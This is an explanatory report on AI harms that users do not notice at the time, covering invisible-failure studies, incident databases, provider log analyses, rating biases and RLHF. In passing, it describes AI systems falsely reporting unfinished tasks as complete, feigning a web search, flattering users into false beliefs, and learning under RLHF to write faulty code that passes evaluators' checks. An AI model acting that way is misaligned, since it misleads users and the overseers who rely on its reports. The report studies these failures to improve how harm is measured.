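# AI Harms That Users Cannot See at the Moment of Interaction

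## What makes a harm invisible at the moment of use

A chatbot is a program that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce a likely continuation of what a user types. An agent is a large language model with access to tools. It can read files, run code and send requests over a network, sometimes taking hundreds of steps before it returns a result. People now use these systems for medical and legal questions, programming, office work and private decisions.

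Wrong AI output sometimes hurts people. Companies, regulators and researchers count these cases to judge how safe a system is. The counts work fairly well when something visibly breaks and somebody complains, but badly when the output looked fine to everyone at the time and the damage came later, or when nobody connected the damage with the AI.

A failure is an output that is wrong or unsuitable by an independent standard, such as a drug reference or a security test, whether or not anyone acts on it. Harm is damage to somebody's health, money, legal position, relationships or abilities. Harm is latent when it follows from an AI output that looked acceptable at the time to both the user and the provider (the company that runs the system).

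A patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, is wrongly told yes, and takes both. A programmer asks for a login page and gets a working one with a security flaw that lets an attacker read the customer database. An office worker has an AI agent merge two spreadsheets, and the agent drops forty rows but reports the job as finished. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example involving persuasion, in which someone in a troubled relationship asks whether their partner is being manipulative. The chatbot confirms the suspicion without question, and the user's picture of the relationship may become less accurate.

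Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, use a related term, "invisible failure", for cases where something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. This was true of 79% of the failures they identified in a large sample of ChatGPT transcripts. The term covers a user who notices a wrong date and closes the window without comment, even though no harm follows. A harm can also go unseen when the user does complain, for example about an answer's tone, and then acts on a wrong dose in the same answer.

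### Why nobody notices

Users often lack the knowledge to see an error. People ask about drug interactions because they do not know about them, and a fluent wrong answer reads just like a right one. The nearest measurement of this comes from *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), in which Potts and Sudhof had language models label about 21,000 ChatGPT transcripts for failures and for the user's skill with AI. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, against 22.1% among the most skilled, who questioned answers and asked for revisions. The true gap is probably smaller, because pushing back on an answer both raises a user's skill rating and makes the failure visible. The study also measured skill with chatbots rather than knowledge of the subject, so a user rated as highly skilled may still know no pharmacology.

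Some harms are invisible at the moment of use, even to an expert, because they have not happened yet. An attacker may not find the security gap in a login page until the following year. A patient may feel well for weeks, and one man fell ill with bromide poisoning only about three months into a dietary change he had made after consulting ChatGPT. A specialist who saw the AI output in such a case could have caught the error, but could not have observed any harm at that point. Latency is the time between the AI output and the moment anyone recognises the error or the harm. It can continue well after the damage is done, as when an attacker copies a company's database for months without the company noticing.

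Other harms cannot be traced to a single message. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. One concerns a fourteen-year-old who formed an attachment to a chatbot character over several months and died by suicide. The researchers point out that no single turn in such an exchange need cross a safety threshold, so checking each output separately cannot catch the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

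That case entered the databases because courts and newspapers notice deaths. When a user grows more suspicious of a spouse over a year, or loses the habit of checking figures, there is no single event for them to notice. Such gradual changes also fit poorly into the public databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports that both of the incident databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one specifies that the event must be sudden.

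### Who can see what

The user sees one conversation and, later, its consequence, with no other cases to compare them with. Where an agent did the work, the user may see a summary of the result and few of the steps. Gradual change is the hardest to notice from this position. A person who follows a chat message by message will hardly notice that it has shifted over several months, but the developer could find such a shift in data pooled from many conversations. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) bases an argument on this difference. It likens the developer to a fiduciary, a person such as a trustee who must act in someone else's interest and cannot meet that duty by remaining ignorant of what she could know.

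Proponents of the argument acknowledge that to detect patterns users cannot, a developer has to watch users more closely, which is a form of power. A developer could also choose a design under which nobody can detect such patterns and cite privacy as the reason, and some would be sincere.

Providers can currently see a great many conversations but almost nothing of what people do afterwards. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot's replies might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It mainly measured the potential for such distortion. In some conversations, it also found reasonable evidence that users had acted on the replies, for instance when they told Claude they regretted sending a relative a message it had drafted. The company could not confirm even these cases because it could observe only snapshots of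 interactions.

Third parties such as doctors, judges and relatives tend to see the consequence of a conversation with an AI, and may never learn that the conversation took place. Some of the people harmed never used the AI themselves. The incidents that Jiao and colleagues coded include girls at a Spanish school whose classmates used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. Customers of a shop with an insecure, AI-written login page do not even know that AI was involved. Outside researchers mostly work from public databases, which hold only what somebody has published or volunteered, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Developers can collect much fuller records about their own systems, but as long as those records stay inside the company, outsiders can neither analyse them nor use them to hold anyone to account.

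So the conversation and the consequence usually sit with different people, and a record of a latent harm needs both.

### Forecasts before release, counts after it

Developers try to estimate before release how often serious failures will occur, but their tests cover far fewer queries than users will send. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, and about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the first million queries after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, even if it produced none on a single try. They then used the ten riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query among tens of thousands would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time.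 Jones and colleagues worry most about forecasts that are too low, because these give developers a false sense of security.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic. Forecast and observed rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 and adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer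 than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In one case, however, the new model used its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as though it had run a search, 21 times as often as predicted.

This is careful work, and the developer deserves credit for checking its own forecasts in public. But the agreement between the two numbers shows only that the graders found roughly the same things after release as before. They labelled the final reply and nothing after it, so both the forecast and the count omit whatever they could not see.

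The list of 20 categories leaves out some harms that users cannot see. "Fabricated facts" applies only when the model's written reasoning indicates that a claim is false and the reply presents it as true. A wrong dose that the reasoning treats as correct does not qualify, though a grader might catch it under "conceals uncertainty" if the model was visibly unsure. Insecure code has no category. Delegated work is covered by a category for replies that claim a task is complete when it is not, and graders found 259 of these per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, or about one in 390. This figure comes from ordinary chat, because the researchers excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, where much delegated work presumably takes place. The categories closest to slow harm cover replies that encourage emotional dependence or reinforce delusions, and graders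 judged these from single replies too.

The count for GPT-5.4 covered the period from 7 to 21 days after release, so it would have missed a harm that surfaced in the second month even if the graders had been able to look for consequences. Williams and colleagues measured the rate of certain misbehaviours in replies, and a low rate does not show that few users were harmed.

### Fixing the unit

An error that nobody acts on is a failure but not a harm, and one failure can cause many harms. A single insecure login page, for example, may expose ten thousand customers. The number of failures and the number of harms therefore need not rise and fall together, so an estimate of unrecorded events needs to specify which it counts. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) presents automatic detectors for eight risk factors for psychological harm, chosen partly because they can be measured from a single response.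 Even if a detector reliably finds a risk factor, that does not establish whether the factor contributes to harm later.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose stating the unit in the question, in the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed], how many [events] per [period]?" Their example covers conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations grew from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share with bad replies fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

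These figures are rough. The share of bad replies comes from OpenAI's results on conversations it had labelled as challenging. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all such conversations and to other companies' chatbots, so the totals may be far too high. In one public database they found, for 2025, three separate cases of actual suicide or self-harm, with four people harmed. Dividing those four people by the four million conversations with a bad reply would not give a reporting rate, because nobody knows how many of those conversations ended in injury.

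### From harm to record

With the unit fixed as harms, four quantities determine what a database ends up holding:

recorded harms = harms that occurred × share recognised × share attributed to the AI × share reported

Recognition happens when someone realises that an error or harm has occurred. Attribution means tracing the harm to a particular AI output. Each share is a proportion of the cases that remain after the previous step.

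Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot's wrong answers harm 1,000 people in a year. In 400 of these cases, somebody realises that harm has occurred. In 40 of those, somebody traces it to the chatbot, and in 10 of those 40, somebody reports it to a body that keeps a record.

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 10

Two chatbots can each have ten harms recorded in a database even if one has harmed 20 people and the other 1,000. This happens if half of the first chatbot's harms were recorded and 1% of the second's. Finding out which chatbot harmed more people takes evidence from outside the database about the share recorded for at least one of them. Mengesha and colleagues list treating sparse or missing data as an absence of harm among the basic problems with raw incident counts.

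The causes of invisibility act on different parts of this chain. The share of harms recognised is lower when users cannot see the error or their trouble has not started yet. Slow change over many sessions lowers both the share recognised and the share attributed, because there is no particular output to trace the harm to. In the example, the largest proportion of cases is lost at attribution. Even if everyone who traced a harm to the chatbot reported it, the database would hold 40 cases and miss 960, which limits what mandatory reporting rules can achieve by themselves.

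The equation leaves out overcounting. It assumes that every record is a real and separate harm, but databases also collect duplicates and general news stories. Mengesha and colleagues found three cases for 2025 after removing both from 77 matching entries.

Comparing one year with the next avoids some of these difficulties, because a constant bias cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this, which is reasonable as long as the shares stay constant, but the shares may change. If a run of newspaper stories about chatbots and medicine raised the share attributed from 0.1 to 0.2, the ten records would become 20 with no change in the number of people hurt. If the errors became subtler and the share recognised fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the records would drop to five, though the number of people hurt would still be 1,000.

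## What conversation logs and user ratings reveal to the provider

The provider holds the conversation, which is half of the record needed to identify a latent harm. Users signal their reactions when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, send a complaint, correct the chatbot, rephrase a question, or stop writing. The provider can also run its logs through a classifier, a program (now often another language model) that sorts conversations into categories such as "the user is frustrated".

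### How much users tell the provider

Rating buttons give the provider very little feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers then had a language model judge the mood of every message that followed a reply, and it detected a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time.

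However, a user's mood is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer she does not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle error. In the logs, the developer with the faulty code appears to be a satisfied customer.

Even users who recognise a serious problem may not press the thumbs-down button. In the user study behind *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons when a reply was unhelpful or irrelevant. When they thought a reply was potentially harmful, some saw the thumbs as only a vote and looked in the menus for a way to report it, while others expected to report it to the chatbot itself. A provider that counts only thumbs-down clicks could therefore miss some of its most serious complaints.

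Corrections typed into the chat carry more detail than ratings, but researchers disagree about their value. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) covers two public collections of chats and describes such feedback in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that it is quite useful. When they gave a model the user's feedback from a real conversation, its revised answer addressed the complaint in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without the feedback. But only 48% of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user who had asked for a pasta recipe added that it should be vegan. So users sometimes correct a response that was not a failure, and they leave many failures uncorrected.

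### Potts and Sudhof's 100,000 conversations

Finding failures that users don't mention requires reading the conversations, and Potts and Sudhof used language models to do this. Their transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and chats tagged as adversarial or explicit from the English conversations, then drew 100,000 at random.

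The labelling had two stages. First, three models read each transcript and marked which of 63 signals it contained. Fifty concerned the chatbot, such as a factual error or an ignored problem, and 13 concerned the user, such as a correction or an expression of frustration. Then a model read a short report of those signals, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible, invisible or mixed (the user had caught some problems and missed others).

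As a check, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately did the second stage on 10,000 transcripts. They gave the same failure label in 94% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than guessing. When the two models read the raw transcripts instead of the signal reports, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62. Potts and Sudhof therefore kept the signal reports and used Opus 4.6 for the full set.

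Opus found failures in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. It labelled 49,368 of these invisible (79%), 7,632 visible (12%) and 5,557 mixed (9%). Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that relies on overt signals would catch just 12% of failures. But the mixed cases also contain overt signals, so such a system should flag about 21% of the failed conversations, though it would miss part of what went wrong in some of them.

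Potts and Sudhof also sorted the failures into eight recurring patterns, which they call archetypes, and one conversation can show several. The table lists the three most common first. Its last column comes from the definitions the annotating models used, since nobody asked the users.

| Archetype | What happens | Did the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops writing before reaching the goal | Unknown |
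| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question | Possibly |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | Apparently not |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with what the user wanted | Possibly |
| Partial recovery | The chatbot or the user spots a mistake, but the correction mends only part of it | Often |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | Possibly |
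| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting and the chatbot repeats itself | Yes |
| Mystery failure | The user does not reach the goal, for no clear reason | Unknown |

Silent mismatches were over-represented in creative writing, and confidence traps in areas of factual knowledge. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where many users are experts who can test the answer and tend to push back. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying more about fields where few failures are visible. However, their main measure of association exaggerates rare combinations, and the differences between subjects are smaller in the plain percentages.

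ChatGPT's models from 2023 and 2024 are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof tested newer models on a sample of 2,000 conversations in which the user had sent just one message. They had two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer the same messages, and labelled the results as before. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the large majority of failures were still invisible.

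### What the 79% measures

That last result was nearly inevitable. A user who sends only one message has no later turn in which to complain, so almost any failure in such a chat is invisible by definition. The rerun shows that newer models fail less often on these prompts, but not whether users complain when the models do fail.

The same difficulty affects the headline figure, because 63% of the 100,000 conversations also had only one user message. Among the longer ones, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof take this as evidence that one-message chats do not account for most of the invisible failures. But if the share is 50% in longer chats and 79% overall, one-message chats must account for at least 58% of all failures and more than 70% of the invisible ones. The 41.7% failure rate in the rerun's sample would imply far fewer failures in one-message chats, so the published percentages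 do not fit together well. The 50% figure is more informative because it covers users who had some chance to react.

Silence is also ambiguous, since the count includes users who noticed the problem and let it pass. Potts and Sudhof's instructions to the annotating models describe a user who "walks away with a false sense of success", but a transcript rarely shows what the user believed on leaving. The confidence trap is the archetype closest to a latent harm. It occurred in more conversations than all the visible failures combined, and so in over 12% of the failed ones. An unknown portion of those users acted on what they had read.

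It is also unclear whether the models labelled the conversations correctly. The 94% agreement is between two models reading the same summary, so it mostly shows that they applied the same rules to it. They agreed much less about the contents of the summary, with a kappa of 0.49 on whether a conversation contained a factual error. When the two models worked from raw transcripts, kappa was only 0.16 for the walkaway, the most common archetype. Potts and Sudhof reviewed samples by hand while developing their categories, but the agreement scores compare models with each other, not with human experts. They explain that checking a single transcript thoroughly can take extensive research.

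Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well a strong model judges answers. They gave it pairs of revised answers, only one of which had fixed the problem the user complained about, and asked which was better. On real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of pairs written by a large model and 54% of pairs written by a small one. The exact figures are uncertain because a model also decided which answers counted as fixed, and on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (kappa 0.24). On answers with planted errors, where agreement with humans was good, the judge chose correctly in 55% and 81% of pairs, respectively.

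In another experiment in the same paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge pairs of answers to questions. It was right 88% of the time on questions where it had been able to fix a planted error unaided, and 72% of the time where it had needed the user's feedback to fix the error. Models seem to miss some of the same kinds of errors in other models' work as in their own. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably find failures in the 2023 transcripts because it is so much more capable than the models that wrote them. It lacks this advantage when it marks its own answers, so the true failure rate of the newer models may be higher than the rerun suggests. The improvement is probably still real, since off-topic replies, which are easy to spot, went from 74 in the 2,000 original conversations to none in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers.

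### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Potts and Sudhof looked for replies that failed the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, the full account of Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, looked for replies that might leave the user worse at running their own life. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions do not match their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals somebody's real values, they rated the potential for each of these:

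- *Reality distortion* covers conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs. It is mild if Claude lets a minor factual error pass and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- *Value judgment distortion* covers users who hand moral judgments over to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion* covers users who hand over decisions or acts that express their values, for example by sending a break-up message as Claude wrote it.

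One Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. A stronger model then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on every type. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had acted on the distortion. The table combines rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary, as shares of all conversations.

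| Type of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that the user acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential for reality distortion is rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

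A model produced the ratings, and only one person checked them, by labelling 50 conversations on seven scales. The model matched that person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Moderate and severe are one level apart, so the rates for severe cases are less certain than they look. The screening step also discarded around 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates.

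These categories also leave out much latent harm. Reality distortion most often came from flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. A chatbot that gives a wrong filing deadline might count as fabricating, but the study was not designed to check whether ordinary factual answers were right. Sharma and colleagues also excluded loss of skill, unless a person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

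### Ratings as a safety signal

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with the thumbs buttons. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. A provider that treated approval as evidence of safety would have judged these conversations safer than average.

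The thumbs-up share fell well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs, but it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it.

Part of this difference comes from the method. The classifier labels an action as distorted largely when the user expresses regret, such as by writing that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". People who express regret naturally give poor ratings. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly kept believing, so they had nothing to regret. The ratings therefore appear to follow users' recognition of harm more closely than the harm itself, which makes them nearly useless for counting latent harms, which users have not yet recognised.

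These data have substantial limitations. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and Anthropic expects them to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it cannot be tied to a particular reply. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The data are therefore good evidence that approval does not rule out this kind of risk, but weaker evidence that users in general prefer conversations that carry it.

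Other developers have also found biases in thumbs data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Users also often skipped the button after a clarifying question and used it after a final, concrete answer. A model trained to maximize such ratings would learn to flatter and to answer before it understood the request. This matters for safety because a clarifying question, such as which other medicines the user takes, sometimes prevents a wrong answer. The developers stopped training directly on predicted ratings and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

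### What the logs leave out

A user who follows Claude's advice and later regrets it may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of users who acted on its advice as lower bounds. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone who asked about divorce in March had filed by June.

People also use more than one chatbot, so no single provider can see all of their conversations. Claude had encouraged some users to think of themselves as cosmic or divine beings, and some of them cited replies from other AI systems as further proof.

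Deletion removes another part of the record. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations, which the company keeps longer, to trace a trend over a year. In that sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell why. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have grown more open about their troubles. Better models may also have made fewer simple errors for people to complain about, which would raise the share of other kinds of rated conversations. The longest record therefore covers only users who chose to leave ratings. If a harm surfaces after the retention period, the conversation that led to it may no longer exist.

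### Outside access to usage data

Until recently, outside researchers could use only the analyses that AI companies chose to publish or public collections such as WildChat, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that gave them another option. Groups at Stanford and Oxford, together with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, each ran their own study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, which Claude answered for every conversation, and they received only categories and totals, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say over what the groups published.

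The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. They did this most often when seeking professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. The Oxford group's early results link users' pushback to Claude refusing or disagreeing, which is another reason not to treat a complaint as proof of an error. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save.

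The researchers could ask questions that Anthropic had not thought of, and the finding about consequential work gives some idea of how much is at stake when an answer is wrong. But they were much less able to verify their results. Since nobody could read the underlying conversations, a badly worded question could produce misleading categories without anyone noticing. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there failed on Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company removed all results from one Oxford question for this kind of reason.

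The appendix also warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in each conversation, it will find one every time, however small. Its labels tend to be harsh, so it may call a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". Anthropic advises against using the labels to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the opposite bias, where the judge overlooked real errors. A model's count of failures can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how researchers put the question.

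None of the three groups could follow a person over time, because each study drew its own random sample from a single period. The pilot left out business accounts and software that connects directly to Claude, which are likely to involve much delegated work. Anthropic has since given six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These employees still cannot access customer data.

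## Why reports come mostly from users who can recognise the error

A user can complain about a wrong answer only after realising that it is wrong. Some groups of users realise this far more often than others, so their complaints take up a larger part of what providers and databases receive. For any group of users,

reports = failures × chance of recognising a failure × chance of reporting it once recognised

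A user who spots a mistake while reading an answer already knows which answer contains it, but people who learn of an error only from its consequences have to work out which answer it came from.

In a hypothetical example, a group of programmers and a group of patients each encounter 1,000 errors in a chatbot's answers. The programmers recognise 60% of the errors, because the code will not run or they know the language. The patients recognise 5%. If both groups report a tenth of the errors they recognise, the programmers file 60 reports and the patients file 5.

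programmers: 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 60

patients: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5

A provider that ranked its problems by number of reports would put coding far ahead of medicine, though both groups met the same number of errors. It could correct for this if it knew the chance that a user recognises an error and the chance that they then report it. For patients these are 5% and 10%, so five reports imply 5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 1,000 errors. But when the chances are small, a small mistake in either one can change the estimate a lot. If patients really recognise only 2.5% of errors, the same five reports imply 2,000.

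Comparisons over time suffer too. Suppose a provider replaces its model, and users still report a tenth of the errors they can recognise.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors users can recognise | 600 | 60 | −90% |
| Errors users cannot recognise | 400 | 380 | −5% |
| All failures | 1,000 | 440 | −56% |
| Reports | 60 | 6 | −90% |

The new model is much better, and a provider could truthfully announce a 90% fall in reports. But failures fell by only 56%, and the errors that users are most likely to act on, because they cannot recognise them, fell by 5%. Each report now represents about 73 failures, up from 17.

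Nobody has measured whether real models improve in quite this way. Developers who fix whatever users complain about would push them in that direction, and training on human approval might do the same.

### How often people spot a wrong answer

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and fever in a child. Ten answers were accurate and five were wrong. On average, 58% of participants disagreed that a wrong answer was accurate, 23% agreed and the rest were neutral. Participants also rejected the accurate answers 14% of the time, so some of the 58% reflects general suspicion.

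The rejection rate varied widely between wrong answers. About 77% rejected the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. Only 42% rejected an answer that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% thought it accurate.

Confident wording did little to make errors harder to spot in this survey. Participants rated the five wrong answers lowest for confidence, whether the text was firm or tentative, so they may have judged confidence partly by whether they believed the content. Disclaimers such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% for answers without one.

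These results probably overstate how well ordinary users recognise errors. Denecke and Gabarron asked people to judge whether each answer was accurate, which few do when they are worried about a symptom. They showed all 15 answers in the same order, so participants could learn as they went. An AI system wrote the wrong answers on request, and no clinician checked which ones were wrong. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the answers significantly more or less, which does not fit well with the idea that recognising errors depends on competence. However, only six of the 115 participants rated themselves as not confident, and a self-rating is a weak measure of knowledge.

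People did worse with mistakes that a model had made without being told to. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and 44% fell into a low-accuracy group. Across three experiments, 300 lay participants found these low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies and reported a high tendency to follow them. This is close to a direct comparison of expert and lay readers, since the physicians doubted answers that lay people accepted.

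The comparison has weaknesses. The low-accuracy group could include answers that most physicians marked "maybe", so some of them may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The doctors on the website often wrote hastily, and participants found their replies harder to understand than the model's, so matching them was not hard. The model is also several generations old.

Users can catch errors without knowing the subject when answers are easy to check. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked mostly non-expert participants to mark model answers as correct, incorrect or evasive. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. For questions about geography and science, and for tasks such as reformatting text, Zhou and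 colleagues found no level of difficulty at which participants reliably avoided accepting wrong answers. Participants often accepted wrong answers even to questions they could tell were hard.

The same study compared older models with larger ones that developers had trained to follow instructions. The newer models gave more correct answers, but they also dodged fewer questions and more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Anyone can see that a chatbot has dodged a question, so this change made failures harder to notice. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or elaborate reasoning, so the error rates do not apply to current chatbots. These can look up a city's population, but a user who wants to check the answer still has to look it up too.

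In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew, and one relied on odd phrasing as a clue. They probably overestimated this ability, since people cannot remember errors they never noticed. Specialists notice some errors that others miss. When experts assessed answers to scholarly questions for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), several worried about plausible but wrong statements that would mislead a non-expert.

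### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters overlook an error, nothing in this process penalises it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of RLHF on two small models, one answering questions about long stories and the other writing programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, though the output was hardly more often correct.

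Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. In another version, the share rose from 47% to 70%, and for programs it rose by about 18 points. Evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The trained model produced faulty programs that passed those tests and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

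The experiment had serious faults, so it is not good evidence for the lopsided improvement in the table above. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories very short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that stood in for human raters never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

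Chandna and colleagues then reran one version of the story task with the full text, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two settings. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and note that this has happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

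The rates Wen and colleagues measured are therefore an unreliable guide to ordinary chatbots. Together, the two studies suggest that a model learns to sound right when it cannot find the correct answer and the rater cannot tell that its answer is wrong. When the model can find the correct answer, training rewards accuracy more. If so, the hidden errors that remain after training should be concentrated in questions that are hard for both the model and its raters.

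### What users report

Some users describe their problems in public. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from Reddit, covering November 2022 to June 2025. A language model extracted the problems people described and sorted them into seven categories from a risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It chose the same category as human coders for 87% of 200 test entries.

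About 58% of the reported problems involved validity or reliability, such as invented facts, inconsistent performance and misread requests. Another 16% involved accountability and transparency, and 9% involved security and resilience, which includes service disruptions. Safety accounted for 6%, fairness for 5%, privacy for 4% and explainability for 1%. Li and colleagues suggest that users mostly report problems that are immediately apparent in daily use, while others are less obvious or appear only in particular circumstances.

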